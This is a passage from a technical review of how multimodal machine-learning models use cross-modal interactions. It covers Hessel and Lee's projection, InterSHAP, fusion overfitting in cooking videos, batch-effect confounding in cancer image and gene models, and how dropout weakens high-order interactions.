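|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words | −3 | 5 | 1 |
| Negative words | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |

All four verdicts are right. For negative words with a smile, the projected score is 0 + (−1) − 0.5 = −1.5, so the verdict changes from sarcastic to sincere. The full set of projected scores is:

| | Smiling face | Frowning face |
|---|---|---|
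| Positive words | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Negative words | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The projected classifier labels every frown as sarcastic. If the four cells are equally common, its accuracy falls from 100 to 50 percent, so the original classifier's accuracy depended on its interaction. The projection moved every score by 2.5. If every original score had been more than 2.5 from zero, no prediction would have changed, and accuracy would not have revealed the interaction.

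Hessel and Lee first checked the method on tasks that require interactions. On their artificial data, projection lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.0 to 53.8 percent. They also tested LXMERT, a Transformer for images and text, on two question answering datasets balanced against single-modality shortcuts. Projection lowered its accuracy from 70.3 to 40.5 percent on VQA v2 and from 60.3 to 41.0 percent on GQA.

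The rules that Dancette and colleagues mined did not show how much models depend on interactions on VQA v2. LXMERT depended heavily on interactions there, but its 30-point loss reflects every interaction that helps on VQA v2, whether that interaction comes from understanding the question or from a habit such as answering "tennis" whenever a racket is in view.

### Seven tasks from social media

Hessel and Lee then tested models on seven tasks built from ordinary posts, which nobody had balanced to require interactions. For each task, they compared a linear additive model with the best of several models that can learn interactions, then projected that best model. Some scores are AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing scores 50.

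| Task | Score | Linear additive model | Best interactive model | Same model after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: author's intent | AUC | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram: semiotic relation of image and caption | AUC | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram: contextual relation of image and caption | AUC | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter: whether the image shows or adds to the text | weighted F1 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
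| Reddit: which of two posts was more popular | accuracy | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter: sentiment, about 600 posts | AUC | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter: sentiment, about 4,000 posts | accuracy | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

On six of the seven tasks, removing the interactions lowered performance by at most 0.2 points. On the larger sentiment task, the interactive model beat the linear one by 4.8 points, but 4.6 of those points remained after projection removed the interactions. Most of the gain must have come from better use of the text and the image separately, so comparing two models is not enough to measure how far one depends on interactions.

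If the models had relied on many chance interactions, projection should have raised their scores on these held-out posts. It did so only on the smaller sentiment task, by 0.4 points. On the six tasks, projection changed only 2 to 5 percent of the answers, so the interactions had little effect, rather than large helpful and harmful effects that cancelled out. On the exception, the Twitter task about image and text, projection changed 14.5 percent of the answers, while retraining the same model from a different random start changed 24.5 percent.

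Hessel and Lee suggested three reasons for these results. The tasks may not need interactions, the models may have had too little data to learn them, or the models' processing of each modality may have been too weak to support them. They stressed that the projection describes particular models on particular data and does not show what a task requires.

The seven tests used 2020-era models, and nobody seems to have repeated them on current ones. The closest later work, *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025), tested multimodal language models on 23 visual question answering benchmarks. Models of different types and sizes often scored well by using each modality independently, with limited dependence on the interaction between them. Many benchmarks designed to prevent text-only shortcuts had made image-only shortcuts more effective.

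### InterSHAP and the share of the output

The projection measures what interactions contribute to accuracy, so it needs labels. *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2025) introduced InterSHAP, which measures the share of a model's output that comes from interactions and therefore needs no labels. InterSHAP is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a joint result among players by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join.

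With two modalities, the calculation needs four outputs for each example. Suppose a classifier gives a clip a 90 percent probability of sarcasm. The probability falls to 60 percent when a neutral stand-in replaces the face, and to 50 percent when stand-ins replace either the words alone or both the words and the face. The words alone add 10 points and the face alone adds none. The interaction is 90 − 60 − 50 + 50 = 30 points, or 75 percent of the total effect of 40. For a whole dataset, InterSHAP averages each effect over the examples and then computes the share from the sizes of those averages.

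Wenderoth and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data with about 100 numbers per modality. When one modality contained all the information, the interaction share of a trained network was 0.2 percent. When the label depended on an XOR across the modalities, the share was 98.0 percent. A network trained on data that contained no information about the label could only guess, but interactions made up 57.8 percent of its output.

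Unlike those in the noise experiment of Lengerich and colleagues, these interactions are cross-modal, and none of them can be predictive.

Wenderoth and colleagues then applied InterSHAP to two medical datasets. One contains RNA and protein measurements from 7,132 blood-forming cells, which the network had to sort into four types. The other is MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive care records, where the models combined hourly measurements with fixed facts such as age to predict a diagnosis group or the patient's risk of death. The researchers also used Hessel and Lee's projection to calculate how much the interactions added to each model's F1 score.

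| Data and model | Interaction share | F1 points gained from interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, XOR across modalities | 98.0% | 43.5 |
| Artificial, no information | 57.8% | 0.6 |
| Blood cells, early fusion | 1.9% | 0.0 |
| Diagnosis, baseline model | 1.2% | 0.0 |
| Diagnosis, MVAE model | 6.8% | 1.2 |
| Risk of death, baseline model | 11.0% | −0.8 |
| Risk of death, MVAE model | 12.3% | 0.9 |

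The two models that predicted risk of death had almost the same interaction share, but the interactions improved one model's score and slightly worsened the other's. A high share therefore shows that a model uses interactions, but those interactions may not be valid.

The blood-cell network depended more on interactions for the two rare cell types. Wenderoth and colleagues concluded that those types benefit from combining the modalities, but chance interactions are an equally good explanation. The rarest type has only 97 cells, about 70 in the training set, and the data contain 560,000 possible pairs of an RNA measurement and a protein. The researchers would need to check the network's accuracy on new cells of that type, but their test set probably contains only about 15 of them.

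Some later papers nevertheless treat a higher share as a success. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that its training method raised the share from 5.78 to 7.32 percent on a humour dataset and from 1.34 to 2.54 percent on MIMIC, and calls this strong evidence of richer complementary interactions. But the share could also rise if the method made the model fit more accidental cross-modal patterns. *MSCR* (2026) also reports higher shares, but supports them by counting how often the model is right when both single-modality models are wrong. This count is better evidence because it checks predictions against the correct labels.

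A model with a lower interaction share can make better predictions. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) compares four ways of combining tissue images and gene activity to predict the survival of brain tumour patients. The simplest method ordered a random pair of patients correctly by survival 64 percent of the time, with an interaction share of 4.8 percent. The other three did so 81 to 82 percent of the time, with shares of 3.0 to 4.5 percent. Swift and colleagues conclude that the better models mainly added up separate signals from the images and gene activity.

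Swift and colleagues considered another explanation, that better fusion filters out spurious interactions, but thought it unlikely. One of their models multiplies features of the two modalities, so it could not suppress interactions, yet its interaction share was still only 3.7 percent. This argument is weak, because a product can behave almost like a sum. If two features both rise from 10 to 11, their product rises from 100 to 121. Each rise alone adds 10, and the interaction adds only 1. They measured the shares on held-out patients. Higher shares on the training patients, especially in the weakest model, would have supported the filtering explanation.

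The shares Swift and colleagues report are also hard to compare with those of Wenderoth and colleagues. The formula in the Swift paper would give a pure interaction a share of only one third, but Swift and colleagues report 99.7 percent for artificial data with a pure interaction. Their code may use a different formula.

### Choices that change the result

The measured share can depend more on what replaces a missing modality than on the choice of model. For one model, Swift and colleagues measured a share of 3.0 percent when they replaced the missing modality with its average over the dataset, 3.5 percent when they used another patient's data, and 12.1 percent when they used zeros. Zeros do not resemble real patient data, so the last figure partly reflects how the model responds to inputs unlike any it was trained on.

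The projection has a similar problem because it relies on artificial pairings. With 500 test examples, only 500 of the 250,000 pairs are real. Suppose half the real clips have positive words with a smile, which the classifier scores 2, and the other half have negative words with a frown, which it scores −2. If it would score both mixed pairs 0, its scores are additive and projection leaves them unchanged. If it would score both mixed pairs 5, projection changes the real scores to 4.5 and 0.5, which turns the negative predictions positive. The classifier gives every real clip the same score in both cases, but removing interactions appears harmful only in the second.

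For the same reason, results depend on which texts and images are in the test set. Adding examples changes the averages, which changes the measured interaction even if the model stays the same.

The scale of the output also affects the measured interaction. Many classifiers add up scores and then convert the total into a probability. Suppose each modality adds 2 to the log-odds, a common scale for such scores, and the probability starts at 50 percent. Either modality alone raises it to 88 percent, and both raise it to 98 percent. The interaction in the probabilities is 98 − 88 − 88 + 50 = −28 points, a share of about 27 percent, although the model only adds the modalities' scores. Hessel and Lee apply the projection to the scores before conversion, and Swift and colleagues use the raw risk score. Wenderoth and colleagues use probabilities, so some of their interaction shares may come from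 the conversion.

A single share also does not show which combinations a model uses. *MultiSHAP* (2025) applies the same kind of calculation to individual words and image patches. It could show, for example, whether the word "sport" and the patch with the racket together raise the score for "tennis".

### Synergy in the data

Estimates of synergy in a dataset are computed from the correct labels, so they describe what a model could learn, which may differ from what it did learn. Yang and colleagues found that combining separately trained single-modality models works much worse when many examples are synergistic, even though the data contains synergy that a model could learn. Conversely, the network trained on data without information learned interactions even though the data contained no synergy.

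Researchers can also estimate synergy from a model's predictions rather than from the labels. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) does this for 26 open models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers recorded each model's answer probabilities with both inputs, then with either the image or the text replaced by random noise that had a typical mean and spread. Models with more synergy were usually more accurate on two of the question sets, a general reasoning test and a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the image, with rank correlations of about 0.75. The correlations were 0.36 and 0.43 on the other two sets, one of which was medical.

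This makes it plausible that the better models combine image and question in useful ways, but the estimate doesn't use the correct answers, so it would also count spurious combinations. Synergy also differs from the interactions in a model's scores. An additive model has no interactions in its scores, but its answers can still depend on both inputs together, as with the "happy" rule. For sound and text in MUStARD, the sarcasm collection, Liang and colleagues estimated a synergy of 0.33 for an additive model and only 0.04 for a general fusion model. Madaan and colleagues' finding of limited dependence on interactions therefore doesn't contradict Xiu and colleagues' finding that synergy goes with accuracy.

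### Training data against held-out data

The projection could detect chance interactions if researchers applied it to the training examples as well as to new ones. Suppose the interactions a model has learned account for 10 points of its training accuracy. The loss from removing them elsewhere depends on their kind:

| Interactions in the model | Training examples | Held-out examples, same source | Examples from another source |
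|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 10 points | about 10 | about 10 |
| Chance | 10 points | about 0 | about 0 |
| Source-specific | 10 points | about 10 | 0, or a gain |

Real models will contain both predictive and chance interactions, and a predictive interaction may also be less useful on new data because the model has learned it imprecisely. So if removing interactions lowered performance somewhat less on held-out data than on training data, the result would be ambiguous. A large drop on training data and none on held-out data would be strong evidence of chance interactions.

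No study of multimodal models seems to have published this comparison. Hessel and Lee recommend computing the projection only on the evaluation data. The closest result is from the network trained on data without information, which had a high interaction share but whose interactions added almost nothing to its score.

The comparison could also show how the network in Kontras and colleagues' rare-interaction task memorised the training examples that required both modalities. If projection did not lower its accuracy on those examples, the network must have memorised them from separate cues in each modality. If accuracy fell to about half, it had memorised them through false interactions.

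Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared training and test interactions in single-modality networks in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples*. They masked parts of images and sentences and expressed each output as a sum of interactions, the effects of groups of inputs. They then averaged each interaction's effect over training examples and over test examples. To calculate similarity, they took the smaller and larger average for each interaction and divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. If two interactions have average effects of 3 and 1 in training and 2 and 2 in testing, the similarity is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6.

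In three image classifiers and a small language model, similarity was lower for higher-order interactions. In other image classifiers, complex interactions appeared mainly after the gap between training and test error had begun to widen, and only on a minority of examples. Many of their effects cancelled out. One would expect this pattern if overfitting consists partly of learning high-order interactions that occur by chance.

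Similarity may fall partly because high-order interactions are rare. If each one affects only a few examples, its average effect will vary between any two samples, even if the network has not overfitted. Comparing two halves of the test set would show how much similarity to expect without overfitting.

*Technical Report* (2025) instead checks whether an interaction also appears in a second network trained on the test examples. This avoids searching for each interaction across many test examples. But an interaction specific to the data source would still pass the check, because both networks learn from the same source.

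## Accuracy under new recording conditions and in new patient groups

Researchers can expose source-specific interactions only by testing a model under new conditions. In *MER-DG*, Yarici and AlRegib (2026) trained models to recognise actions in cooking videos from some kitchens, then tested them on videos from a kitchen that was not in the training data.

### Sound and motion in a quiet kitchen

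Suppose a model learns to recognise cutting from videos shot in quiet home kitchens. The knife's motion and the rhythm of chopping are each signs of cutting in any kitchen. In a quiet kitchen, the sound also starts and stops with the knife. The model can rely on this matched timing instead of learning to recognise either sign by itself. In a noisy restaurant kitchen, other sounds fill the pauses, so the timing no longer matches and a model that relies on it makes mistakes.

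Yarici and AlRegib call this failure fusion overfitting. The rule in their example would be a source-specific interaction, but it is only an illustration, because they did not measure kitchen noise or compare quiet kitchens with noisy ones.

Their main data come from EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of videos with sound. The model has to recognise eight actions, such as cutting, washing and pouring, in three kitchens. The researchers trained it on two kitchens and tested it on the third, repeating this until they had tested it on each kitchen. One encoder turns the video into a list of numbers called features, and another does the same for the sound. A fusion module combines the two lists into a prediction. Training adjusts all three parts together to reduce errors in that prediction.

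| Model | Accuracy in the training kitchens | Accuracy in unseen kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 76.45% | 59.46% |
| Sound alone | 55.37% | 44.17% |
| Video and sound, fused | 77.21% | 59.09% |
| Video encoder of the fused model, tested alone | 73.28% | 56.53% |
| Sound encoder of the fused model, tested alone | 52.49% | 42.32% |

Adding sound to video raised accuracy by 0.8 points in the training kitchens but lowered it by 0.4 points in unseen ones. A modified training method reached 62.82 percent in the unseen kitchens with the same two modalities, so the sound does contain useful information about those kitchens that ordinary fusion failed to use.

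However, little of the fall in accuracy is specific to fusion. Between the training kitchens and the unseen ones, the fused model lost 18.1 points, while the video-only model, which cannot contain a cross-modal interaction, lost 17.0 points.

The structure of the network also makes the knife example less plausible as an explanation. Each encoder reduces the whole clip to a single list of numbers, 2,304 for video and 512 for sound. The fusion module can detect whether sound and motion coincide only if both lists record when things happened. If the module just adds a score from each list, it cannot detect this. Yarici and AlRegib describe the module only as late fusion. They also tried a module that uses attention between the modalities, which can represent interactions. Its accuracy in unseen kitchens was almost the same, at 59.48 percent.

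### What the encoders had learned

As their main behavioural evidence, Yarici and AlRegib report that the fused model's encoders did worse when tested separately than encoders that were also trained separately. In unseen kitchens, the difference was 2.93 points for video and 1.85 for sound. They conclude that joint training made the encoders overfit to conditions in the training kitchens.

But the encoders did worse in the training kitchens too, by 3.17 points for video and 2.88 for sound. If they had mainly learned features that work only in the training kitchens, the drop should have been larger in unseen kitchens, but it was slightly smaller. The result is compatible with fusion overfitting, because an encoder whose features are useful only when combined with the other encoder's would do worse by itself everywhere. It is equally compatible with undertraining, in which the encoders stop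 improving once the fused prediction is right, as in modality competition.

The researchers also used three measures of alignment to compare features directly between clips of the same action from training and unseen kitchens. If an encoder represents an action in the same way everywhere, the features should form similar patterns in both. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), rates similarity from 0 to 1. For video, it was 0.186 when the encoder was trained alone and 0.147 in the fused model. For sound, it was 0.263 and 0.187. The other two measures were 14 to 22 percent lower in the fused model.

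CKA normally compares two representations of the same examples. Clips from different kitchens do not pair up naturally, and Yarici and AlRegib do not explain how they matched them. If the matching was arbitrary, the score depends partly on how many independent directions the features vary in. For unrelated random features with d equally strong directions and n clips, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 100 clips, it would rise from 0.17 to 0.23 if d rose from 20 to 30, although the features would still be unrelated. The fused model's lower alignment could therefore be partly due to its features varying in fewer independent directions.

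The variety of the features is what the effective rank measures:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is direction i's share of the total variation, measured by singular values. Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 70 percent and three others have 10 percent each, the effective rank is about 2.6. Joint training lowered the effective rank from 265.5 to 235.9 for video and from 163.6 to 144.1 for sound. This is a reduction of 11 to 12 percent, though Yarici and AlRegib call it a collapse.

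For the third measure, they trained a classifier to predict from a clip's features which of the three kitchens it came from. Its accuracy was 81.87 percent with the video encoder trained alone and 82.69 percent with the one from the fused model. For sound, accuracy rose from 65.41 to 67.14 percent. This is the most direct evidence that joint training makes features more specific to a kitchen, but the increases are small.

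Together, the measures make it plausible that joint training leaves each encoder with somewhat narrower features. Because they examine one encoder at a time, they can't show that the fused model relies on combinations of picture and sound. A unimodal shortcut, such as a video encoder recognising washing by the colour of a particular sink, could produce the same results.

Hessel and Lee's projection would test the diagnosis more directly. If the fused model relies on source-specific interactions, removing them should lower its accuracy on new clips from the training kitchens but not on clips from unseen kitchens.

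### A penalty for narrow features

As a remedy, Yarici and AlRegib add a penalty that keeps each encoder's features varied. They call it modality-entropy regularisation, where entropy measures how widely the features spread. The penalty has two terms, and both apply to each encoder separately.

The marginal term keeps each feature from becoming nearly constant:

L_marg = (1/D) Σ max(0, 1 − σ_d)

D is the number of features, and σ_d is the standard deviation of feature d across the clips in the current training batch. A feature with a standard deviation of 0.4 adds 0.6 to the sum, and one with a standard deviation of 1 or more adds nothing.

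The spectral term discourages features that repeat each other:

L_spec = −(1/D) log det(C + εI)

C is the table of correlations between features, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The determinant, det, is close to 1 when the features are uncorrelated and close to 0 when some can be predicted from the rest. For two features with correlation r, the determinant is about 1 − r², so the term is about 0 when the features are uncorrelated and 0.83 when r is 0.9.

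The features cannot become fully uncorrelated within a batch, because its 48 clips can vary in at most 47 independent directions and the encoders have 512 and 2,304 features. The spectral term can only spread the clips more evenly over those directions.

The researchers weight the two terms equally, multiply their sum by 3 and add the result to the ordinary loss. The table shows how this changed accuracy, in percentage points.

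| Model | Change in the training kitchens | Change in unseen kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Video alone | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Sound alone | −0.03 | −0.16 |
| Video and sound, fused | −0.33 | +3.73 |
| Video encoder of the fused model, tested alone | +2.64 | +2.08 |
| Sound encoder of the fused model, tested alone | +2.48 | +1.39 |

With the penalty, the fused model's accuracy in unseen kitchens rose from 59.09 to 62.82 percent, 3.4 points higher than video alone. The penalty made almost no difference to models with one modality, so it corrects a problem that arises only when the encoders train together.

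The results for the fused model are the strongest support for Yarici and AlRegib's diagnosis. Its accuracy fell slightly in the training kitchens and rose elsewhere, as one would expect if the penalty weakened a rule that worked only in the training kitchens. If the penalty had made the model better at recognising actions in general, accuracy should have risen in the training kitchens as well. Undertrained encoders could also explain the results, because both encoders improved in the training kitchens when used alone. The fused model may have been able to make up for weak encoders in familiar kitchens but needed better ones in unseen kitchens.

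The penalty also increased the effective rank, to 290.0 for video and 204.2 for sound, as expected, because the spectral term directly rewards varied features. The drop in the kitchen classifier's accuracy, to 79.58 percent for video and 62.59 percent for sound, is more informative, because more varied features could easily have made the kitchen easier to identify.

It is less clear that the fused model improved because of variety. The marginal term alone raised accuracy in unseen kitchens to 62.55 percent, which accounts for 3.46 points of the 3.73-point gain. An encoder can satisfy that term by multiplying all its features by a constant, which adds no information, so part of the gain could come from the change in scale. The spectral term alone raised accuracy to 61.19 percent. In SimMMDG, an existing method that separates shared features from modality-specific ones, the spectral term alone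 added more (1.21 points) than the marginal term alone (0.63).

The penalty worked better than the standard safeguards against overfitting that the researchers tried on the same model. Accuracy in unseen kitchens was 59.45 percent with dropout, 59.82 with weight decay and 60.21 with label smoothing, which trains the model to give slightly less confident answers. Adding noise to the features lowered accuracy to 58.96. But another existing method, CMRF, reached 63.91 percent without the penalty and 64.60 with it.

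Yarici and AlRegib also used a dataset in which humans, animals and cartoon figures perform the same seven actions. When trained on two of these groups and tested on the third, a model with ordinary fusion of video and sound averaged 63.70 percent accuracy, and the penalty raised this to 71.43 percent. Most of the gain came from testing on humans, where accuracy rose by 13 points, while on cartoons it rose by only 1.4. Another method, which trains the two encoders to give similar features to clips of the same action, reached 70.86 percent without the penalty.

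The penalty raised accuracy from 53.98 to 54.65 percent when the model was trained on video and sound from only one kitchen. This small gain is uncertain because two different pairs of training and test kitchens have identical published results to two decimal places, both with and without the penalty, which is more likely a copying error than a coincidence.

Finally, the researchers replaced all the sound features with zeros when testing in unseen kitchens. Ordinary fusion was right 48.15 percent of the time, while the same video encoder alone reached 56.53 percent, so the video features contained information that the fusion module did not use properly without sound. The penalty reduced this gap from 8.4 to 4.3 points. This fits the claim that fusion made the modalities depend on each other, although zeros could also reduce an additive model's accuracy.

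The penalised model also lost less accuracy when the researchers added random noise to the features. That comparison favours the penalised model, because the marginal term pushes the standard deviation of every feature up to at least 1, and the same amount of noise disturbs large features less than small ones.

### When images and genes share a confounder

Medical models may be used with different equipment and a different mix of patients than in training. Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, using data from 8,979 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection covering many types of cancer. Each patient had a microscope image of tumour tissue and a measurement of the tumour's gene activity.

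Pretrained models first turned every image and every gene measurement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Steiner and colleagues then used data from 4,938 patients to train further models, without labels, that place the two kinds of embedding in a common space. One was canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of image numbers and of gene numbers that correlate most strongly across patients. Another followed CLIP and gave the image and genes of the same patient similar representations and those of different patients dissimilar ones. Two more models separated what the modalities share from what is specific to each.

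The researchers' diagnostic method, DECAT, takes one modality and one label at a time and gives one of four outcomes:

- Shared signal means that the modality predicts the label, the other modality supports the signal, and the prediction is stable across groups of patients.
- Spurious signal means that the modality predicts the label but the prediction depends on the mix of patients.
- Modality-specific signal means that the prediction is stable but only one modality supports it.
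- No signal means that the modality does not predict the label.

When the evidence is too weak for any of these, the result is "indeterminate". To reach an outcome, DECAT goes through four steps:

1. It checks whether the image and gene representations of the same patient are more similar than those of randomly matched patients.
2. It trains a simple classifier on one modality and checks that the classifier does better than classifiers trained on shuffled labels.
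3. If the model separates shared from modality-specific information, DECAT compares how well each part predicts the label.
4. It checks whether classifiers trained on two groups of patients rank a third group in the same order, and whether the scores are distributed differently in the second and third groups. If the order agrees but the distributions differ, it calls the signal spurious.

Steiner and colleagues added a batch effect to simulated data. A batch effect is a technical difference between groups of samples, such as those from different hospitals. When a strong batch effect was the only signal in both modalities, the image and gene representations of the same patient still agreed more than expected by chance. If a hospital stains its slides darkly and also processes its gene samples in an unusual way, both modalities contain information about the hospital, so they will agree without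 sharing any biology. Agreement between modalities therefore does not prove that a prediction is valid.

The same problem led to false diagnoses. In simulations with 1,000 patients per group and labels that depended on the batch effect, DECAT wrongly classified the signal as shared in 25 percent of cases for CCA and 20 percent for CLIP when the groups differed along the confounder. When the difference between the groups was unrelated to the confounder, the average for the two models rose from 22 to 72 percent. The models that separated shared from modality-specific information produced no such errors in that test, and DECAT classified 86 percent of their cases as indeterminate.

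On the real data, the corresponding figures were 94 percent for CCA and 92 percent for CLIP, but Steiner and colleagues acknowledge that most of these errors were to be expected. They made the labels from the directions in which images and genes correlated most strongly, dividing the patients at the median of each. They counted these labels as confounded because cancer type influences both modalities. But they assigned patients to the test groups at random, which gave every group a similar mix of cancers, so the fourth step had almost no difference to detect. In another analysis, they counted "shared" as the right answer for the same kind of label.

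### Accuracy within one type of cancer

Comparing patients with the same type of cancer gives clearer evidence of confounding. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in Hessel and Lee's tests, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of patients with two cancers, and 80 percent of patients with the first cancer have many mutations, compared with 20 percent with the second. A model that recognises only the type of cancer has an AUROC of 0.80 for predicting many mutations. Among patients with the same cancer, its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives them all the same score.

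Steiner and colleagues compared AUROC within cancer types with AUROC across all patients for three labels, using the image representation from the CLIP model. AUROC was lower within cancer types by 0.24 for tumour mutational burden (the number of mutations per million DNA letters), 0.08 for the patient's age and 0.06 for mutations in the gene TP53. Much of the apparent ability to predict mutational burden therefore came from differences between cancer types.

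A model that relies on these differences could still work well in a hospital that treats the same mix of cancers, but it would be of little use to a clinic that treats only one.

The problem also occurs within a single type of cancer. Among 1,038 breast cancer patients, a classifier based on TITAN, a pretrained model for tissue images, predicted mutations in the gene CDH1 with an AUROC of 0.891. Among patients with lobular tumours, a subtype with a distinctive appearance, its AUROC was 0.488, about the same as guessing. So the classifier may have been recognising the subtype rather than the mutation.

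DECAT can give a warning without cancer-type labels. As the researchers gradually filled the third group with patients who had extreme values, such as a very high mutational burden, DECAT flagged the signal as spurious increasingly often. They also tested five image-only models on predicting mutations in 16 genes. DECAT raised more warnings for the model-gene pairs whose accuracy fell most within cancer types, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94.

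A perfect predictor would also trigger these warnings, so they do not prove confounding. If the third group consists of patients with many mutations, a perfect test for mutations will give most of them high scores. The group's score distribution will then differ from those of the other groups while the order of patients stays consistent, which meets DECAT's definition of a spurious signal. Within breast cancer, Steiner and colleagues found that warnings became more frequent as the classifiers became more accurate, and they note that differences in the warning rate partly reflect this. Accuracy may also explain the rank correlations, since a classifier with a high AUROC across all patients has an AUROC that can drop further within cancer types.

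The study also tests representations rather than fusion. Each classifier received the representation of only one modality, so none could contain an interaction between image and genes. An image classifier that recognises the type of cancer instead of a mutation is using a unimodal shortcut, even if training with gene data helped to produce the representation. The image-only models had the same fault.

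### Hospitals and survival prediction

Models that predict how long patients will live do combine the modalities. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Pan-Cancer Integrative Histology-Genomic Analysis via Interpretable Multimodal Deep Learning*, fused tissue images with genomic data for 14 types of cancer from TCGA. According to Howard, Kather and Pearson's letter *Multimodal deep learning* (2023), fusion did better than either modality alone for 12 of the 14. They ask whether the improvement reflects a batch effect. *Multimodal Prototyping for cancer survival prediction* (2024) reports an improvement for nine of the 14, in a summary that also covers an earlier model from 2021.

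The concern is reasonable because hospitals differ in more than their equipment. *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* (2022), a review of models for stained tissue images, notes that survival and gene activity both vary between contributing sites in TCGA. It also describes image models that could identify the site without being trained to. A model can therefore predict survival partly by recognising the hospital. Steiner and colleagues cite the letter for an estimate that batch effects between sites accounted for about 30 percent of a multimodal model's performance. The estimate covers the model's overall performance, so it does not show how much of the gain from fusion was due to the hospitals.

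A batch effect can make fusion look useful even when there is no interaction between modalities. Suppose patients come equally from two hospitals, and survival is worse at one of them. The image identifies the correct hospital for 80 percent of patients, and so do the genes, with independent errors. Each alone has an AUROC of 0.80 for telling the hospitals apart. Adding the two predictions raises the AUROC to about 0.90, so the fused model will also predict survival better. The fused model would still be additive, and its gain would disappear among patients from a single hospital.

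An interaction could have the same effect if neither modality alone identified the hospital. Suppose four hospitals use two slide scanners and two gene-sequencing machines, each in a different combination. If survival is poor only at the two hospitals where scanner and machine come from the same manufacturer, the labels have the same pattern as the sarcasm table. A model could then learn a source-specific interaction between scanner and machine. Such interactions may be rare, since interactions of any kind made up only a small part of the output in the brain tumour models that Swift and colleagues measured.

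Testing on patients from other hospitals would expose both kinds of batch effect. The 2022 review reports that two research groups advise against using patients from the same site in both training and validation. Many evaluations divide patients in other ways. *Multimodal Survival Modeling in the Age of Foundation Models* (2025), for example, divided 7,982 TCGA patients into five groups balanced by age, sex, race, ethnicity, deaths and type of cancer. This balancing does not keep patients from the same hospital in the same group.

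To find out how much of fusion's benefit depends on the hospitals, researchers would have to compare the fused model with the single-modality models under both kinds of split. If fusion's advantage shrank when the test patients came from new hospitals, batch effects would be a likely cause, though differences between the hospitals' patients could also contribute. Small samples would make the answer uncertain for some cancers. Chen and colleagues' data include 284 cases of one type of kidney cancer, with only about 43 observed deaths. Splitting these cases by hospital would leave some test groups with almost no deaths.

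## Trials of limits on the form of the interaction

The penalty in the kitchen experiment applied to each encoder's features and did not restrict how the fusion combined them. Other methods restrict the combinations themselves, usually by making complex ones harder to learn. This should help against chance interactions, because most possible combinations are complex, but it also makes the true rule harder to learn when that rule is complex.

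### Dropout and the order of an interaction

Input dropout sets each input to zero with probability p at every training step, independently of the others. A product of k inputs becomes zero unless all k survive, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. If m is 1 for an input that survives and 0 for one that does not, then over many steps

average of (m₁x₁)(m₂x₂)…(mₖxₖ) = (1 − p)ᵏ · x₁x₂…xₖ

At a dropout rate of p = 0.5, a single input keeps 50 percent of its effect, a product of two inputs 25 percent, of three 12.5 percent, and of four 6.25 percent. Lengerich and colleagues proved this, although they mistakenly give 12.5 percent for four inputs. The formula has an additional term for interactions that are not simple products. They also showed that the weight changes caused by an interaction shrink by the same factor, so the network learns high-order interactions more slowly.

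Most software multiplies the surviving inputs by 1/(1 − p), which restores the average of the product, but the bias remains. The product is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − p)ᵏ when it survives and zero otherwise. For a model with a single weight on the product, the weight that minimises squared error is (1 − p)ᵏ times the true one, however much training data there is.

With 25 inputs and p = 0.5, this decay slows the growth in the number of possible interactions but does not cancel it, although Lengerich and colleagues write that the two "effectively cancel". Multiplying the number of interactions by the surviving share gives 12.5 for single inputs, 75 for pairs, 287.5 for triples and about 791 for groups of four. Groups of four outnumber single inputs by 506 to 1 without dropout and by 63 to 1 with it. The product keeps rising up to groups of eight, where it reaches about 4,200.

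Dropout would need extreme rates to cancel the growth. With 25 inputs, it would have to remove 92 percent of them to bring pairs down to the level of single inputs. With 1,000 words and 1,000 image features, it would have to remove 99.8 percent to do the same for cross-modal pairs.

Dropout can be useful without cancelling the growth. In the pure-noise experiment, where every learned effect is spurious, Lengerich and colleagues compared input dropout with activation dropout, which removes units inside the network. With 32 units per layer, both kinds shrank the learned effects, especially those of high order. With 128 units per layer, input dropout still shrank them, but activation dropout made little difference. Activation dropout acts on interactions between hidden units, and a single hidden unit can contain an interaction between inputs. The same applies to dropout in a fusion layer, where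 each feature may depend on many words or pixels.

*Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (2021) also proves that dropout weakens interactions between inputs. It reports that these interactions are strongly related to overfitting and proposes an additional training loss that targets them.

Weight decay, which penalises large weights, was a poor substitute for dropout on the noise data. It weakened interactions only modestly, and at settings above 0.2 the networks learned constant functions. The two methods are much more similar in generalised linear models, where Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) showed in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* that dropout is approximately a penalty on squared weights, applied after rescaling the features. These models contain no interactions unless someone supplies them as features, so dropout cannot treat orders of interaction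 differently.

Early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted the data completely, works well with dropout, although it does not target interactions either. Networks tend to learn simple functions first, and dropout delays the complex ones further.

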